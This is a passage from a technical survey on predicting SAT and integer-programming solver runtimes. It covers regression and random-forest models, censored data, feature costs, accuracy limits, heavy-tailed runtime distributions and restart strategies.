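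where ε is a small positive number. To solve this, put the feature vectors into a matrix X, one row per instance, and the log running times into a vector y. Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives (XᵀX + εI)w = Xᵀy, where I is the identity matrix, and therefore

w = (XᵀX + εI)⁻¹ Xᵀy

The penalty matters because many features are nearly identical. Suppose that two features are equal on every training instance and that the right prediction is their common value. The weights (1, 0), (½, ½) and (500, −499) all fit the training data exactly. On a new instance where the features are 1.0 and 1.1, the first two choices predict 1 and 1.05, but the third predicts −48.9, a running time of about 10⁻⁴⁹ seconds. Ridge regression gives weights very close to (½, ½), because that pair has the smallest sum of squares of all the pairs that fit. Without the penalty, the formula for the weights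 needs the inverse of the matrix XᵀX, which doesn't exist in this case.

A weighted sum can't represent every relationship. On random 3-SAT, running time rises and then falls as the ratio of clauses to variables increases, but a straight line can't do both. Adding the square of the ratio as a feature lets the model fit a peak. Adding the product of two different features lets the effect of one depend on the value of the other. The method is still linear regression, with more features. In the auction study, Leyton-Brown and colleagues added every square and pairwise product, which increased the number of features from 25 to 350 and improved the predictions considerably.

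With 138 features, the same expansion gives 9,729, which is too many for large data sets and makes it easy to fit noise. Hutter and colleagues describe forward selection, the solution that the portfolio SATzilla used for years. It starts with no features and repeatedly adds the one that reduces the error most. It measures error by cross-validation, which repeatedly fits the model on part of the training data and checks it on the rest. Once it has 30 features, it forms their 465 squares and products and runs the selection again to pick up to 20 terms for the final model. This is fast, but the first round may leave out a feature that is informative only in a product.

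### Random forests

A regression tree predicts running time by applying a series of yes-or-no tests to an instance's features, such as whether a formula has more than 10,000 clauses. The training program tries every feature and threshold, and picks the split that leaves the two groups with the least variation in log running time around their own means. It then splits each group the same way. For a new instance, the tree applies the tests until the instance reaches a final group, then returns the mean log running time of the training instances in that group.

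A single tree is unstable, because a small change in the data can change an early split and everything below it. A random forest averages the predictions of many different trees. Hutter and colleagues use ten trees and make them differ by letting each split consider only a random half of the features. They estimate the forest's uncertainty from the spread of the ten predictions and the spread of running times inside each final group.

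A forest's prediction is an average of log running times from the training data, so it always lies between the shortest and the longest of them. Quadratic regression has no such limits. Suppose it gives a weight of 0.02 to the square of a feature that stayed within 3 standard deviations of its mean in training. The term then never added more than 0.18 to the log running time. If the feature is 100 standard deviations from the mean in a new instance, the term adds 200, which multiplies the predicted time by 10²⁰⁰. In practice, one of Hutter and colleagues' ridge models predicted a log running time above 10¹⁰⁰ on a varied collection of integer programs. A tree splits instances by whether a feature is above or below a threshold, so an extreme value has the same effect as a moderately high one.

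Forests also handle mixed collections better because an early split can separate, say, industrial formulas from random ones, and the tree then fits each kind on its own. A regression has one set of weights for all the formulas, so the random ones affect its predictions for the industrial ones. Leyton-Brown and colleagues still preferred regression in 2009, partly because the size of a forest grows with the amount of training data. By 2012, Hutter and colleagues had found that forests were the best method overall, although simpler models did about as well or slightly better on some uniform collections.

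The limits on a forest's predictions are a drawback when an instance would take longer than any run in the training data. If the longest of those runs took an hour, the forest will never predict more than an hour, even for an instance that would take a year. Its prediction can still indicate that a run will be among the slowest, but not how long the run will take.

### Runs that never finished

Some solver runs in the training data don't finish within the timeout. They provide only a lower bound on the runtime, since a run stopped after an hour would have taken more than an hour, and possibly far more. Statisticians call such data right-censored. The same problem arises in studies of lifespan when some subjects are still alive.

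Most work on runtime prediction has recorded runs that hit the timeout as if they had finished at exactly that time, which biases the model towards short times. Suppose five runs have true times of 10, 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 seconds, and the timeout is 3,600 seconds, so the last two don't finish. If all five have the same features, the model can only predict their average on the log scale.

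| Treatment of the two unfinished runs | Log times | Average | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| True times, if someone had waited | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 3.00 | 1,000 s |
| Recorded as 3,600 s | 1, 2, 3, 3.56, 3.56 | 2.62 | about 420 s |
| Left out | 1, 2, 3 | 2.00 | 100 s |

Leaving the unfinished runs out is even worse here, because it removes the hardest instances from the data.

A method by the statisticians Schmee and Hahn treats each timeout as a lower bound on the run's true time. It first fits a model to the finished runs. For each unfinished run, it takes the model's predicted distribution of log times, removes everything below the timeout, and uses the mean of the rest as the run's estimated log time. It then refits the model with these estimates included, and repeats the estimating and refitting until the predictions stop changing.

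In the example, the log runtimes of the finished runs have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1. For a normal distribution with these values, the part above the timeout has a mean of about 3.99, or roughly 9,700 seconds. Using this value for both unfinished runs raises the prediction from 100 seconds to about 620. If the standard deviation stays at 1, further rounds raise it to about 720 seconds, which is still below the true value of 1,000 but closer than either shortcut gets. The prediction remains too low because the method has to assume a shape for the unobserved part of the distribution, and the two longest runs took longer than this assumption suggests.

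Hutter and colleagues adapted the method to random forests. They draw a different random value from the cut-off distribution for each tree, because giving every tree the same filled-in value would make the trees' predictions too similar and the forest's uncertainty estimates too low. They tested this by imposing short timeouts on runs whose true times they knew. When all runs had the same timeout, the corrected forest's predictions were unbiased for running times up to about twice the timeout, which is a small range when running times vary by factors of thousands. Its predictions of long runs were much better when the timeout varied between instances.

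Recording the timeout as the running time is crude, but it gave good predictions below the timeout. It is therefore adequate for predicting whether a run will finish in time, but not how much longer a user would have to wait if it doesn't.

### Solver settings as inputs

Most solvers have settings, such as how often to restart or which rule to use for choosing the next variable. A model can take these settings as inputs along with the features of the instance. It then predicts the solver's runtime for a given combination of settings and instance, and a user can search for settings with a short predicted runtime.

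Some solver settings are numbers and can go into the model directly. Others are choices from a list, and numbering the options 1, 2 and 3 would impose an order that doesn't exist. The standard solution is one input per option, set to 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the rest. Tree-based models can avoid these extra inputs by splitting the options into two groups.

Hutter and colleagues count about 8 × 10¹⁷ combinations of the 26 settings in the SAT solver SPEAR, even with only a few values for each numerical setting, and about 2 × 10⁴⁷ combinations of the 76 settings in CPLEX. They drew 1,000 combinations at random for each solver and ran each combination on every instance in their collections, which took more than 60 years of processor time. They needed that much data for a careful evaluation, but a few hundred runs were often enough for a useful model. With a timeout of 300 seconds each,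 150 runs take at most 12.5 hours on one machine.

The type of model matters more when predicting for settings and instances together than for instances alone. A plain weighted sum adds the contributions of settings and features separately, so it predicts the same best settings for every instance. A model needs product terms or splits to represent a restart rule that helps on some formulas and hurts on others. On a mixture of hardware and software verification formulas, the tree-based models reproduced such patterns well. The other models, including ridge regression with product terms, learned which formulas were hard but hardly distinguished good settings from bad ones.

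### What the features cost

The time spent computing the features counts against any benefit from the prediction. Hutter and colleagues group their features into levels by how long they take to compute, with each level including the faster ones, and report average times for each level. The solver here is MiniSat, and timeouts count as one hour.

| Formulas | Average solving time | Cheap features | Up to moderate | All features |
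|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software verification | 0.89 s | 4.9 s | 34 s | 59 s |
| Hardware verification | 834 s | 11 s | 78 s | 136 s |
| Industrial competition formulas | 1,146 s | 24 s | 85 s | 231 s |

Prediction is no use for saving time on the software verification formulas. MiniSat solves the average formula in under a second and needed at most 5.3 seconds for any of them, while even the features that are quickest to compute take 4.9 seconds on average. For the other two collections, computing these features adds only 1 or 2% to the average solving time.

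Computing features is worthwhile only if the predictions save more time than the computation takes. Suppose a user wants to skip runs that would reach a one-hour timeout, and the model identifies them perfectly. Computing all the features for an industrial formula takes 231 seconds on average, so the user saves time only if more than about 6% of the runs would time out. With only the features that are quick to compute, the threshold is below 1%. Real models make mistakes, which raises both thresholds. The slowest features are often not worth the extra time anyway, because on every SAT collection the predictions made without them were statistically about as good as the best.

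For some formulas, computing the features takes far longer than average. On one industrial formula, computing all of them took about 6,000 seconds, longer than the timeout for solving it, so the feature program needs its own timeout. Hutter and colleagues replace a missing feature with its average over the collection, so that it has little influence on the prediction.

Features that are slow to compute can still be worth computing when a user reuses them many times. Someone tuning a solver might run it on the same formulas under thousands of different settings, and the features of those formulas never change. In that case, it can be reasonable to spend longer computing a formula's features than the solver takes to solve it.

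## How accurate runtime predictions are, and where they fail

Good models usually predict running time to within a factor of two to five on instances from the same source as the training data, but no such limit applies to the error on instances from other sources.

### Accuracy on familiar instances

Leyton-Brown and colleagues used ridge regression, with squares and products of features, to predict how long the solver march_hi would take on random 3-SAT formulas with 400 variables. In one set of formulas, the ratio of clauses to variables ranged from 3.26 to 5.26, and the model had an RMSE of 0.31 on held-out formulas, a typical error of a factor of 2. In the other set, the ratio was always 4.26, and the RMSE was 0.56, or a factor of about 3.6. Runtimes in the first set are easier to predict because the ratio alone explains much of their variation. The most important term in the first set's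 model multiplied a formula's distance from the ratio 4.26 by the average number of clauses that short local searches satisfied. In both sets, predictions were considerably better for unsatisfiable formulas, where a lucky guess can't end the search early.

An RMSE is hard to interpret without knowing the spread of the running times. A model that ignores all features and always predicts the average log time has an RMSE equal to the standard deviation of the log times. If running times are spread evenly on the log scale, that RMSE is 0.29 for a range of 1 to 10 seconds and 1.44 for a range of 0.01 to 1,000 seconds. An RMSE of 0.3 would be worthless for the first range and excellent for the second.

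The same survey compares ridge regression with random forests on four other collections of problems. The first mixes industrial, handmade and random formulas from SAT competitions. The second consists of random travelling-salesman problems for the solver Concorde. The other two contain integer programs for CPLEX. One is a mixture of publicly available problems, and the other is a set of conservation problems about which land to protect for a species of woodpecker.

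| Solver and instances | RMSE, ridge regression | RMSE, random forest |
|---|---|---|
| MiniSat, mixed competition formulas | 0.95 | 0.55 |
| Concorde, random travelling-salesman problems | 0.41 | 0.45 |
| CPLEX, mixed integer programs | 1.1 | 0.72 |
| CPLEX, woodpecker conservation | 0.20 | 0.03 |

Forests did much better on both mixtures, where ridge regression occasionally made enormous errors, but ridge regression was slightly ahead on the uniform travelling-salesman problems. The woodpecker result, a typical error of 7%, is among the best the researchers had seen and is not a guide to accuracy elsewhere. Even the ridge model for MiniSat, whose predictions were typically off by a factor of 9, usually separated fast runs from slow ones.

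Forests also kept most of their accuracy when both the instance and the solver's settings were new. In four such tests with CPLEX and the SAT solver SPEAR, the RMSE was between 0.42 and 0.54.

### Guessing the answer first

Separate models for satisfiable and unsatisfiable formulas, called conditional models, can be simpler and more accurate than one model for both. But to choose the right one, a user has to know whether the formula is satisfiable, which is what the solver is supposed to find out.

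Xu, Hoos and Leyton-Brown, in *Hierarchical Hardness Models for SAT*, got around this by also predicting whether each formula was satisfiable. They used four collections of at least 20,000 formulas each, about half of them satisfiable. Two contained random 3-SAT formulas with 400 variables, one with varying ratios of clauses to variables and the other with the ratio fixed at 4.26. The third encoded the problem of deciding whether a partly filled Latin square (a grid in which each symbol appears once in every row and column) can be completed. The fourth encoded graph-colouring problems. A classifier used the same quickly computed features as the runtime models to estimate the probability that a formula was satisfiable. It was right for 98% of the random formulas with varying ratios, 86% of those with the fixed ratio, 96% of the Latin squares and 73% of the colouring problems.

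Guessing "satisfiable" whenever the ratio is below 4.26 already gets 96% right, so the 98% is only a small improvement. The 86% is more surprising, since the ratio gives no information there and a coin flip would get about half right. Five features did as well as the full set on both random collections.

A simple way to use the classifier would be to pick the more likely answer and apply the matching runtime model. This goes wrong when one model is much worse than the other on formulas of the wrong kind. For the solver SatELite on Latin squares, applying the satisfiable-only model to every formula gave an RMSE of 1.49, while the unsatisfiable-only model gave 0.68. If a formula is only slightly more likely to be satisfiable, the unsatisfiable-only model is still the safer choice. Xu and colleagues therefore combined the two predictions:

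ŷ = p·ŷ_sat + (1 − p)·ŷ_unsat

In this hierarchical hardness model, ŷ_sat and ŷ_unsat are the log times that the two conditional models predict. A second learned function computes the weight p, which is between 0 and 1, from the features and the classifier's output.

| Formulas | Solver | RMSE, single model | RMSE, hierarchical | RMSE, better conditional model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, varying ratio | satz | 0.385 | 0.344 | 0.329 |
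| Random, ratio 4.26 | satz | 0.420 | 0.413 | 0.343 |
| Latin squares | MiniSat | 0.574 | 0.500 | 0.305 |
| Graph colouring | MiniSat | 1.022 | 1.024 | 0.682 |

The last column uses whichever conditional prediction was closer for each formula, so it is a limit that no real model can be expected to reach. Part of its advantage is hindsight, since the better of any two noisy predictions beats either one alone. The hierarchical model comes close to this limit where the classifier is almost always right, but gains nothing on the colouring problems, where the classifier is often wrong. It adds almost no computation, though, since it uses features that the runtime models need anyway.

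For SatELite on Latin squares, runtime predictions were more accurate when the classifier was confident in either answer. A probability near one half is therefore a warning that the predicted time may be far off.

### Two questions that work at six sizes

Leyton-Brown and colleagues tested whether predicting satisfiability from features that are quick to compute works only on small formulas. They used random 3-SAT formulas at the phase transition, ranging from 100 variables, which take milliseconds to solve, to 600, which take about a day. They trained a decision tree with at most two splits on only the 100-variable formulas, and left out all probing features.

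The tree first checks how much the variables' distances from the nearest whole number vary, relative to their mean, in the linear-programming relaxation. If they vary enough, it predicts "satisfiable". Otherwise it checks how unevenly the variables' occurrences divide into plain and negated ones, and predicts "satisfiable" if the division is uneven enough and "unsatisfiable" if not.

The tree was right more than 65% of the time at every size, and statistical tests found no sign of a decline. It was right for 70 to 80% of the formulas it classified as unsatisfiable and 60 to 70% of those it classified using only the first question, but it did no better than chance on the rest.

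This is good evidence that a signal that takes little compute can remain predictive when problems get much harder, at least for one random generator. But the tree's two features are scaled so that the average formula of a given size scores 0, so the researchers had to generate many formulas of each new size to find that average. Someone with a single large industrial formula couldn't do this, because they have no generator to produce others like it.

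### Newer formulas and graph neural networks

The standard SAT features date from 2012, and competition formulas have grown since then. In *Revisiting SATZilla Features in 2024*, Shavit and Hoos (2024) tested the old feature program on formulas from the 2023 SAT Competition, with a limit of 180 seconds per group of features. It could compute even the most basic group, which includes the number of variables and clauses, for fewer than 80% of the formulas. They rewrote the program with a newer preprocessor and newer solvers for the probes, and the new version computed this group for every formula. Some of the slower graph features became harder to obtain, because the new preprocessor often produces larger formulas.

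The new features lowered the RMSE of random forests for every solver in the 2022 and 2023 competitions, by up to 26%. For one variant of the solver Kissat, the RMSE fell from 0.84 to 0.69, which means the typical error in predicted runtime fell from a factor of about 7 to a factor of about 5. Accuracy in predicting satisfiability rose by up to 3%. These gains are substantial for what was largely maintenance work, and they suggest that a runtime model gets worse if nobody updates its features.

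Graph neural networks could remove the need for handmade features. They take the formula as a graph, for example with one node per variable, one per clause, and an edge between each variable and every clause it appears in. Each node holds a list of numbers and repeatedly updates it using its neighbours' lists. The network then combines all the lists into a single prediction. *GraphBench* (Stoll, Qian and colleagues, 2025) tested five network designs, including GCN+, on a collection of more than 100,000 formulas. The networks received only the shape of the graph, while random forests and XGBoost, another method based on trees, were trained on the 2024 features for comparison. The table covers formulas with at most 3,000 variables and 15,000 clauses.

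| Solver | RMSE, handmade features | RMSE, best network | RMSE, GCN+ on the variable–clause graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kissat | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| BreakIDKissat | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| KissatMABDC | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.86 |
| AMSAT | 0.74 | 0.61 | 0.61 |

The researchers know of no earlier method that beat the handmade features at predicting running time. The middle column somewhat overstates the networks' accuracy, because it shows the best of up to 14 combinations of network and graph for each solver. Some other combinations were far worse, with an RMSE of up to 1.05 for Kissat. GCN+ did best for three of the solvers but was clearly less accurate than the handmade features on the fourth, even though that solver is also a variant of Kissat.

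The networks also ran out of memory on larger formulas, even on an H100, a high-end data-centre processor. These are the formulas whose runtimes users most want to predict, and only the older method, which uses handmade features, produced results for them, with RMSEs of 0.62 to 0.70.

These RMSEs aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones. Stoll and colleagues record a run that hits the timeout as ten times the limit, so a run that finishes just before the limit and one that would finish just after it differ by one unit on the log scale. Their targets are also noisy because the same solver can take very different times on the same formula, and no model that predicts a single number can remove that part of the error.

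Some recent work predicts something other than running time. *Green ACO* (2026) uses twelve features, computed in one pass through the formula, to set the search budget for a program that tries to satisfy as many clauses as possible. *Learning Structural Hardness for Combinatorial Auctions* (2026) first tried to replace the commercial solver Gurobi with graph networks. The networks didn't beat Gurobi on standard auctions, so the project turned to predicting which auctions need Gurobi.

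A model can also rank solvers well while predicting their runtimes poorly. *Empirical hardness of finding optimal Bayesian network structures* (Malone, Kangas and colleagues, 2017) studied programs that search for the network of dependencies that best fits a data set. A model using two measures of size picked the fastest program almost every time. But the same model's predicted times were often wrong by a factor of 10 to 100, and improving them required more features. A tenfold error rarely changes which program looks faster when one needs a second and another an hour, but it matters a great deal to someone deciding whether a run will finish by a deadline.

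### What an error means for a timeout

Suppose a model's errors on a base-10 log scale follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5, and the timeout is 1,000 seconds. A predicted time of 100 seconds is 2 on this scale and the timeout is 3, so the run times out only if the model underestimates by at least two standard deviations, which has about a 2% chance. A prediction of 300 seconds is 2.48, only 1.05 standard deviations below the timeout, and the chance rises to about 15%. To keep the chance below 1%, a user would have to accept only predictions under about 69 seconds.

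These numbers depend on assuming a normal distribution, which is convenient but probably inaccurate. Xu and colleagues point out that fitting a regression by least squares implicitly treats the errors as normal with the same variance for every instance. Their own results contradict the assumption of equal variance, since errors were larger when the classifier was unsure. Hutter and colleagues consider normality much less realistic for running times than for the quality of solutions found by local search.

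Prediction errors probably also vary more near the timeout. *Quantifying SMT Solver Instability for Formal Verification* (2026) timed two SMT solvers, which extend SAT solving to arithmetic and other theories, on 60,000 mutated queries. Harder queries had more variable running times, even relative to their average. The paper also predicts significant instability among queries hard enough to time out.

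To see how much the shape matters, suppose nine predictions in ten have errors with a standard deviation of 0.3, the tenth has errors with a standard deviation of 1.3, and the user can't tell which is which. The overall standard deviation is still 0.5, because 0.9 × 0.3² + 0.1 × 1.3² = 0.25. The last column below gives the highest possible chance for any error distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5. By Cantelli's inequality, the chance of an error of at least k is at most 0.25/(0.25 + k²).

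| Predicted time | Chance of timeout, normal errors | Chance of timeout, mixed errors | Highest possible chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 s | 0.003% | 0.6% | 6% |
| 30 s | 0.1% | 1.2% | 10% |
| 100 s | 2.3% | 2.2% | 20% |
| 300 s | 15% | 7% | 48% |

At 100 seconds, the normal and mixed errors give almost the same chance of a timeout. At 10 seconds, where a user would feel safest, the normal assumption makes that chance about 200 times smaller than the mixture does. At 300 seconds, it overstates the risk. The RMSE is the same in both cases, so a user can't use it to decide which column is right.

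With enough data, a better method is to count how many held-out instances with predictions near 100 seconds timed out. Among 500 such instances, normally distributed errors would produce about 11 timeouts, so 30 would be strong evidence that the errors are not normal. The check should also cover short predictions, since the shape of the error distribution matters most there. It has to count timeouts directly, because if the data record an unfinished run as taking exactly 1,000 seconds, the largest underestimates are missing from the errors and the tail of their distribution looks thinner than it is.

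Another option is to predict a whole distribution of running times. *Bayes DistNet* (2020) does this with a neural network that can learn from a few runs per instance, even if some are unfinished. Its predictions get worse as more runs are cut off by timeouts. In one test on formulas that encode factoring problems, the share of predicted probability that fell outside a plausible range (up to 1.5 times the longest observed run) rose from 3% with the fewest cut-off runs to 20% with the most.

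### New sources, sizes and solvers

The conditional models also show how badly a regression can do on unfamiliar instances. Xu and colleagues trained a model for the solver satz only on satisfiable random formulas with varying ratios, then tested it on both satisfiable and unsatisfiable ones. The RMSE was 5.48, against 0.385 for a model trained on both. The first model probably did badly because nearly all the satisfiable formulas have ratios below 4.26, so it had to extrapolate to higher ones. When every formula had the ratio 4.26, training only on satisfiable formulas raised the RMSE just from 0.420 to 0.459. The highest RMSE was 14.9, for a model for the solver sato trained on unsatisfiable Latin squares. In all these cases the test formulas came from the same generator as the training data, and two industrial collections can differ much more.

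Random forests avoid such absurd numbers because their predictions stay within the range of the training data, but this also makes their errors harder to notice.

Most published accuracy figures don't measure how well a model predicts runtimes for instances unlike those it was trained on. Shavit and Hoos, for example, trained and tested within each year's competition, so their results don't show how well a model trained on the 2022 formulas would do on those from 2023. There is reason to expect a drop, since Malone and colleagues found that a data set's origin significantly affected how their solvers compared with one another. A more informative test would hold out whole families of instances from training.

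Larger instances cause a similar failure, even when they come from the same generator. The two-question tree kept its accuracy from 100 to 600 variables because "satisfiable" and "unsatisfiable" are the only possible answers at any size, but running time grew from milliseconds to a day over the same range. A forest trained to predict running time on the 100-variable formulas would predict milliseconds for the largest ones too, and be wrong by a factor of millions. A regression could extrapolate the growth, but only if its terms had the right form. Larger instances reduce accuracy much less when the training data include large instances, as the results with handmade features on GraphBench's larger formulas show.

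A model also applies only to the solver that produced its training data. If a new version is twice as fast on every formula, each log time falls by 0.3, and a few test runs are enough to correct the model. But improvements are rarely that uniform. A new version that detects symmetry might solve pigeonhole formulas in a second instead of timing out, and run no faster on anything else. No single correction works for both kinds of formula, so someone has to run the new version on many instances and refit the model.

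Hardness can differ even more between solvers of different kinds. Fravel and colleagues searched for formulas that would be slow for all three solvers in their portfolio, but march, a solver outside the portfolio, solved the two hardest in 0.63 and 0.42 seconds. The gap can be wider still between a solver and a language model. *Solver-Hard Is Not Model-Hard* (2026) found that neither clause density nor the number of conflicts in a SAT solver's run reliably predicted whether language models judged the same formulas correctly.

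### Rare hard cases

A model with a low average error can still be badly wrong on a few formulas. Among Gent and Walsh's 100,000 easy random formulas with a ratio of 2, the median needed one branch and the worst needed 98,996. Suppose a model has an RMSE of 0.3 on the other formulas and predicts one branch for the worst. Its prediction for that formula is off by a factor of about 100,000, or 5 on the log scale. The squared error of 25 adds only 0.00025 to the mean squared error over 100,000 formulas, so the RMSE rises from 0.3000 to 0.3004. If researchers held out a random 15% of the formulas for testing, there would also be an 85% chance that the test set didn't include the worst one.

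More training data may not help. If one formula in 100,000 is of this kind, a training set of a million would contain about ten, and a model could learn to recognise them only if the features measured something they had in common. Gent and Walsh think the cause is an early wrong guess. If they are right, whether the solver makes that guess can depend on its random seed, which no feature of the formula measures.

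## Runtime as a distribution: heavy tails and restarts

Many solvers make random choices, so their running time on a given formula varies from run to run. The same solver can finish in a second with one random seed and take a day with another. Its running time on one formula is a random variable X, and the distribution of X is called the runtime distribution.

### Separating the instance from the run

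A solver's runtimes can vary across a collection of formulas because some formulas need more work, or because the solver's random choices turned out better on some runs than on others. One run per formula can't separate these explanations. Running the solver thousands of times on a single formula, changing only the seed, shows how much of the variation comes from chance.

A backtracking solver normally gives each variable a heuristic score and branches on the best one. Gomes, Selman and colleagues (2000), in *Heavy-Tailed Phenomena in Satisfiability and Constraint Satisfaction Problems*, randomized three such solvers by breaking ties at random. Where ties were rare, they treated all scores within a set percentage of the best as equal. The randomized solvers still record which values they have tried, so they never search the same part of the search tree twice and can prove that a problem has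 no solution.

Repeated runs also help explain the exceptionally hard formulas that turn up among mostly easy ones. *Statistical Regimes Across Constrainedness Regions* (Gomes, Fernández and colleagues, 2005) reports that renaming the variables often makes these formulas easy. A randomised solver usually solves them quickly too, though an occasional run takes longer than all the others combined. The difficulty comes from the formula combined with the order in which the solver makes its choices.

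### Heavy tails

A runtime distribution has a heavy tail if the chance of a long run falls only as a power of its length:

P(X > x) ~ C·x^(−α)

C and α are positive constants, and "~" means that the ratio of the two sides approaches 1 as x grows. A smaller α means a heavier tail. If α = ½, doubling x multiplies the chance by 2^(−½), or about 0.71. A run that has lasted an hour then has about a 71% chance of lasting at least another hour, and a run that has lasted a day has the same chance of lasting another day. With an exponential distribution, the chance of finishing in the next minute is the same however long the run has lasted.

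The value of α determines whether the mean and variance are finite. The mean of a running time X is the integral of P(X > x) from 0 to infinity. Since P(X > x) falls like x^(−α) for large x, this integral is finite only if α > 1. The mean of X² is the integral of 2x·P(X > x) over the same range, so the variance is finite only if α > 2.

| α | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 < α ≤ 1 | infinite | infinite |
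| 1 < α ≤ 2 | finite | infinite |
| α > 2 | finite | finite |

Gomes and colleagues reserve the term "heavy-tailed" for α below 2. One of their illustrations amounts to tossing a coin until heads and tails are equal in number. Half of the games end after two tosses, but about 1% last more than 5,000. Here α is ½, so the mean length is infinite. The running average over many games never settles, because sooner or later a game longer than any before it pushes the average up again.

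To check data for a heavy tail, one can plot P(X > x) against x on log-log axes. A power-law tail appears as a straight line with slope −α, while an exponential tail curves downwards more and more steeply.

### Ten thousand runs on one instance

In the best-known experiment in the 2000 paper, Gomes and colleagues ran a randomised solver 10,000 times on the same problem, which was to complete an 11-by-11 Latin square with 30% of its cells already filled in. They counted backtracks, the points where the solver undoes a decision. The median was 1, but 0.5% of the runs were still unfinished after 100,000 backtracks, and these runs alone add at least 500 to the mean. On a school timetabling problem, 80% of the runs finished within 1,000 backtracks, but 5% hadn't finished after a million.

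They estimated α for eight combinations of problem and solver.

| Problem | Estimated α |
|---|---|
| Latin square, order 11, 30% filled | 0.466 |
| Latin square, order 15, 30% filled | 0.319 |
| Latin square, order 15, 40% filled | 0.153 |
| Latin square, order 30, 55% filled, stronger propagation | 0.392 |
| School timetabling | 0.219 |
| Logistics planning, solver Satz | 0.360 |
| Logistics planning, solver Relsat | 0.670 |
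| Register allocation | 0.102 |

The estimates use roughly the longest 30% of runs and allow for runs stopped at a limit, usually a million backtracks. All are below 1, which implies an infinite mean. Relsat, which learns some clauses by analysing its conflicts, has a lighter tail than Satz on the same planning problem, though still a heavy one.

Tails like these limit the accuracy of any single-number prediction. If the whole distribution follows a power law, the base-10 logarithm of the running time has a standard deviation of 0.434/α. For α = 0.466 that is 0.93, so even a prediction based on the exact distribution would typically be off by a factor of 8 or 9 for the next run.

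Heavy tails are common but not universal. Gomes and colleagues found them on most of the solvable instances that were large enough to need real search, including most of two dozen further Latin squares. Some easy solvable instances had none. No unsolvable instance had them either, probably because no lucky guess can end such a search early. This is mildly good news for people who check programs, since a correct program gives an unsatisfiable formula. Such a formula may take very long to solve, but the time should vary less from run to run, at least for this type of solver.

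The local search program Walksat also showed no heavy tail on the logistics problem, where both tree-search solvers did.

Strictly speaking, no complete solver has an infinite mean runtime, because its search tree is finite. With 50 yes-or-no variables, the tree has at most 2⁵⁰ leaves, about 10¹⁵, so any power-law tail must end there. This limit hardly matters in practice. Suppose the number of leaves a run searches, X, follows P(X > x) = x^(−½) up to the limit. The median is then 4 leaves and the mean about 67 million. The average of a thousand runs would typically be only a few thousand, because almost all of the mean comes from runs too rare to appear in the sample.

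### Early mistakes and backdoors

Gomes and colleagues attribute heavy-tailed runtimes to a few critical variables, present in most problems, that are hard to set correctly. Once those are right, the rest follow easily. In a timetable, for example, placing a few awkward classes may settle nearly everything else. A run is short if the solver happens to set the critical variables well at the start. If it gets one wrong, it may try exponentially many settings of the other variables before returning to the mistake.

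Williams, Gomes and Selman (2003), in *Backdoors To Typical Case Complexity*, made the idea precise. A backdoor is a set of variables that, once assigned values, leaves a formula some fast procedure, such as unit propagation, can settle. A backdoor is weak if at least one assignment to its variables lets the procedure find a solution, and strong if the procedure can settle the formula under every assignment, so the strong definition also covers unsatisfiable formulas. A solver given a strong backdoor of 10 variables would need to try at most 1,024 assignments, even if the formula had 10,000 variables. Many formulas from applications have small backdoors, while random 3-SAT formulas generally don't. A solver has to search without a list of the backdoor variables, so its running time depends heavily on how soon it branches on them.

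A short calculation shows how early mistakes can produce a power law. After a wrong choice, the solver has to search a subtree that contains no solution. Suppose that the chance of this subtree being more than d levels deep is qᵈ, for some q below 1, and that searching a subtree of depth d takes bᵈ steps. The search takes more than x steps if the depth exceeds log x / log b, so

P(X > x) = q^(log x / log b) = x^(−α), with α = log(1/q) / log b

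Each extra level is q times as likely as the one before but takes b times as long, so its contribution to the mean is qb times as large. The mean is infinite if qb is at least 1. With b = 2, the mean is infinite for q = 0.7, where α is about 0.51, and finite for q = 0.4, where α is about 1.32.

Gomes and colleagues tested this account in 2005 on random constraint problems with 17 variables that each took one of 8 values. They varied p, which sets how many pairs of values the constraints forbid, and ran a simple randomised solver on each instance at least 10,000 times without a cutoff. At p = 0.05 and 0.07, most runs were short but the running times had heavy tails, and deeper solutionless subtrees were exponentially rarer, as the calculation assumes. At p = 0.19 and 0.24, close to the phase transition at about 0.25, the running times no longer had heavy tails and the subtree depths no longer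 followed the exponential pattern. Almost every run was long, so the times varied much less.

### What a restart costs

If long runs come from bad early choices, a solver can stop after a while and start again with a new seed. Suppose it restarts whenever a run reaches a cutoff c, and write T for the expected total time. The first run takes min(X, c) on average. With probability P(X > c) it fails, and the solver is back where it started, so

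T = E[min(X, c)] + P(X > c)·T

and therefore

T = E[min(X, c)] / P(X ≤ c)

Suppose a solver's runtime X has P(X > x) = x^(−½) for x ≥ 1, which gives it an infinite mean. With restarts at cutoff c, the expected total time is the expected time per run divided by the probability that a run finishes by c. The expected time per run is the integral of P(X > x) from 0 to c. The part up to 1 contributes 1, because no run finishes before then, and the part from 1 to c contributes 2√c − 2, for a total of 2√c − 1. The probability of finishing by c is 1 − 1/√c. At c = 4 the expected total time is 3 divided by ½, which is 6. Setting the derivative to zero gives √c = 1 + 1/√2, so the best cutoff is about 2.9, with an expected total time of about 5.8.

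| Cutoff c | Expected total time |
|---|---|
| 1.01 | 203 |
| 2 | 6.2 |
| 2.9 | 5.8 |
| 4 | 6.0 |
| 10 | 7.8 |
| 100 | 21 |
| 10,000 | 201 |
| none | infinite |

The cutoff need not be exact. Any cutoff from 2 to 10 takes at most about a third longer than the best one. But a cutoff just above the shortest possible run wastes a lot of time, because almost every run is stopped before it finishes.

Restarts remove the heavy tail as well as lowering the mean. With c = 4, half of all runs succeed, so the chance of needing more than 40 units of time is 1 in 1,024, compared with about 16% without restarts. The chance that k runs in a row fail is P(X > c)ᵏ, which falls exponentially with k.

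The 2000 paper reports the same pattern on real problems. Satz took 108 minutes on the logistics planning problem without randomisation, and 95 seconds on average with random choices and restarts. The table gives the mean number of backtracks over 100 trials for some of the cutoffs Gomes and colleagues tried.

| Cutoff (backtracks) | Mean total backtracks |
|---|---|
| 4 | 147,816 |
| 8 | 5,509 |
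| 16 | 1,861 |
| 32 | 2,405 |
| 250 | 13,456 |
| 128,000 | 307,550 |

At the best cutoff, only 0.9% of runs succeeded, but failed runs were short enough that this didn't matter. With restarts, two circuit-design problems that the deterministic solver had not solved in over 24 hours took 165 seconds and 17 minutes. On a blocks-world planning problem with no sign of a heavy tail, restarts only cut the time from 30 minutes to 23.

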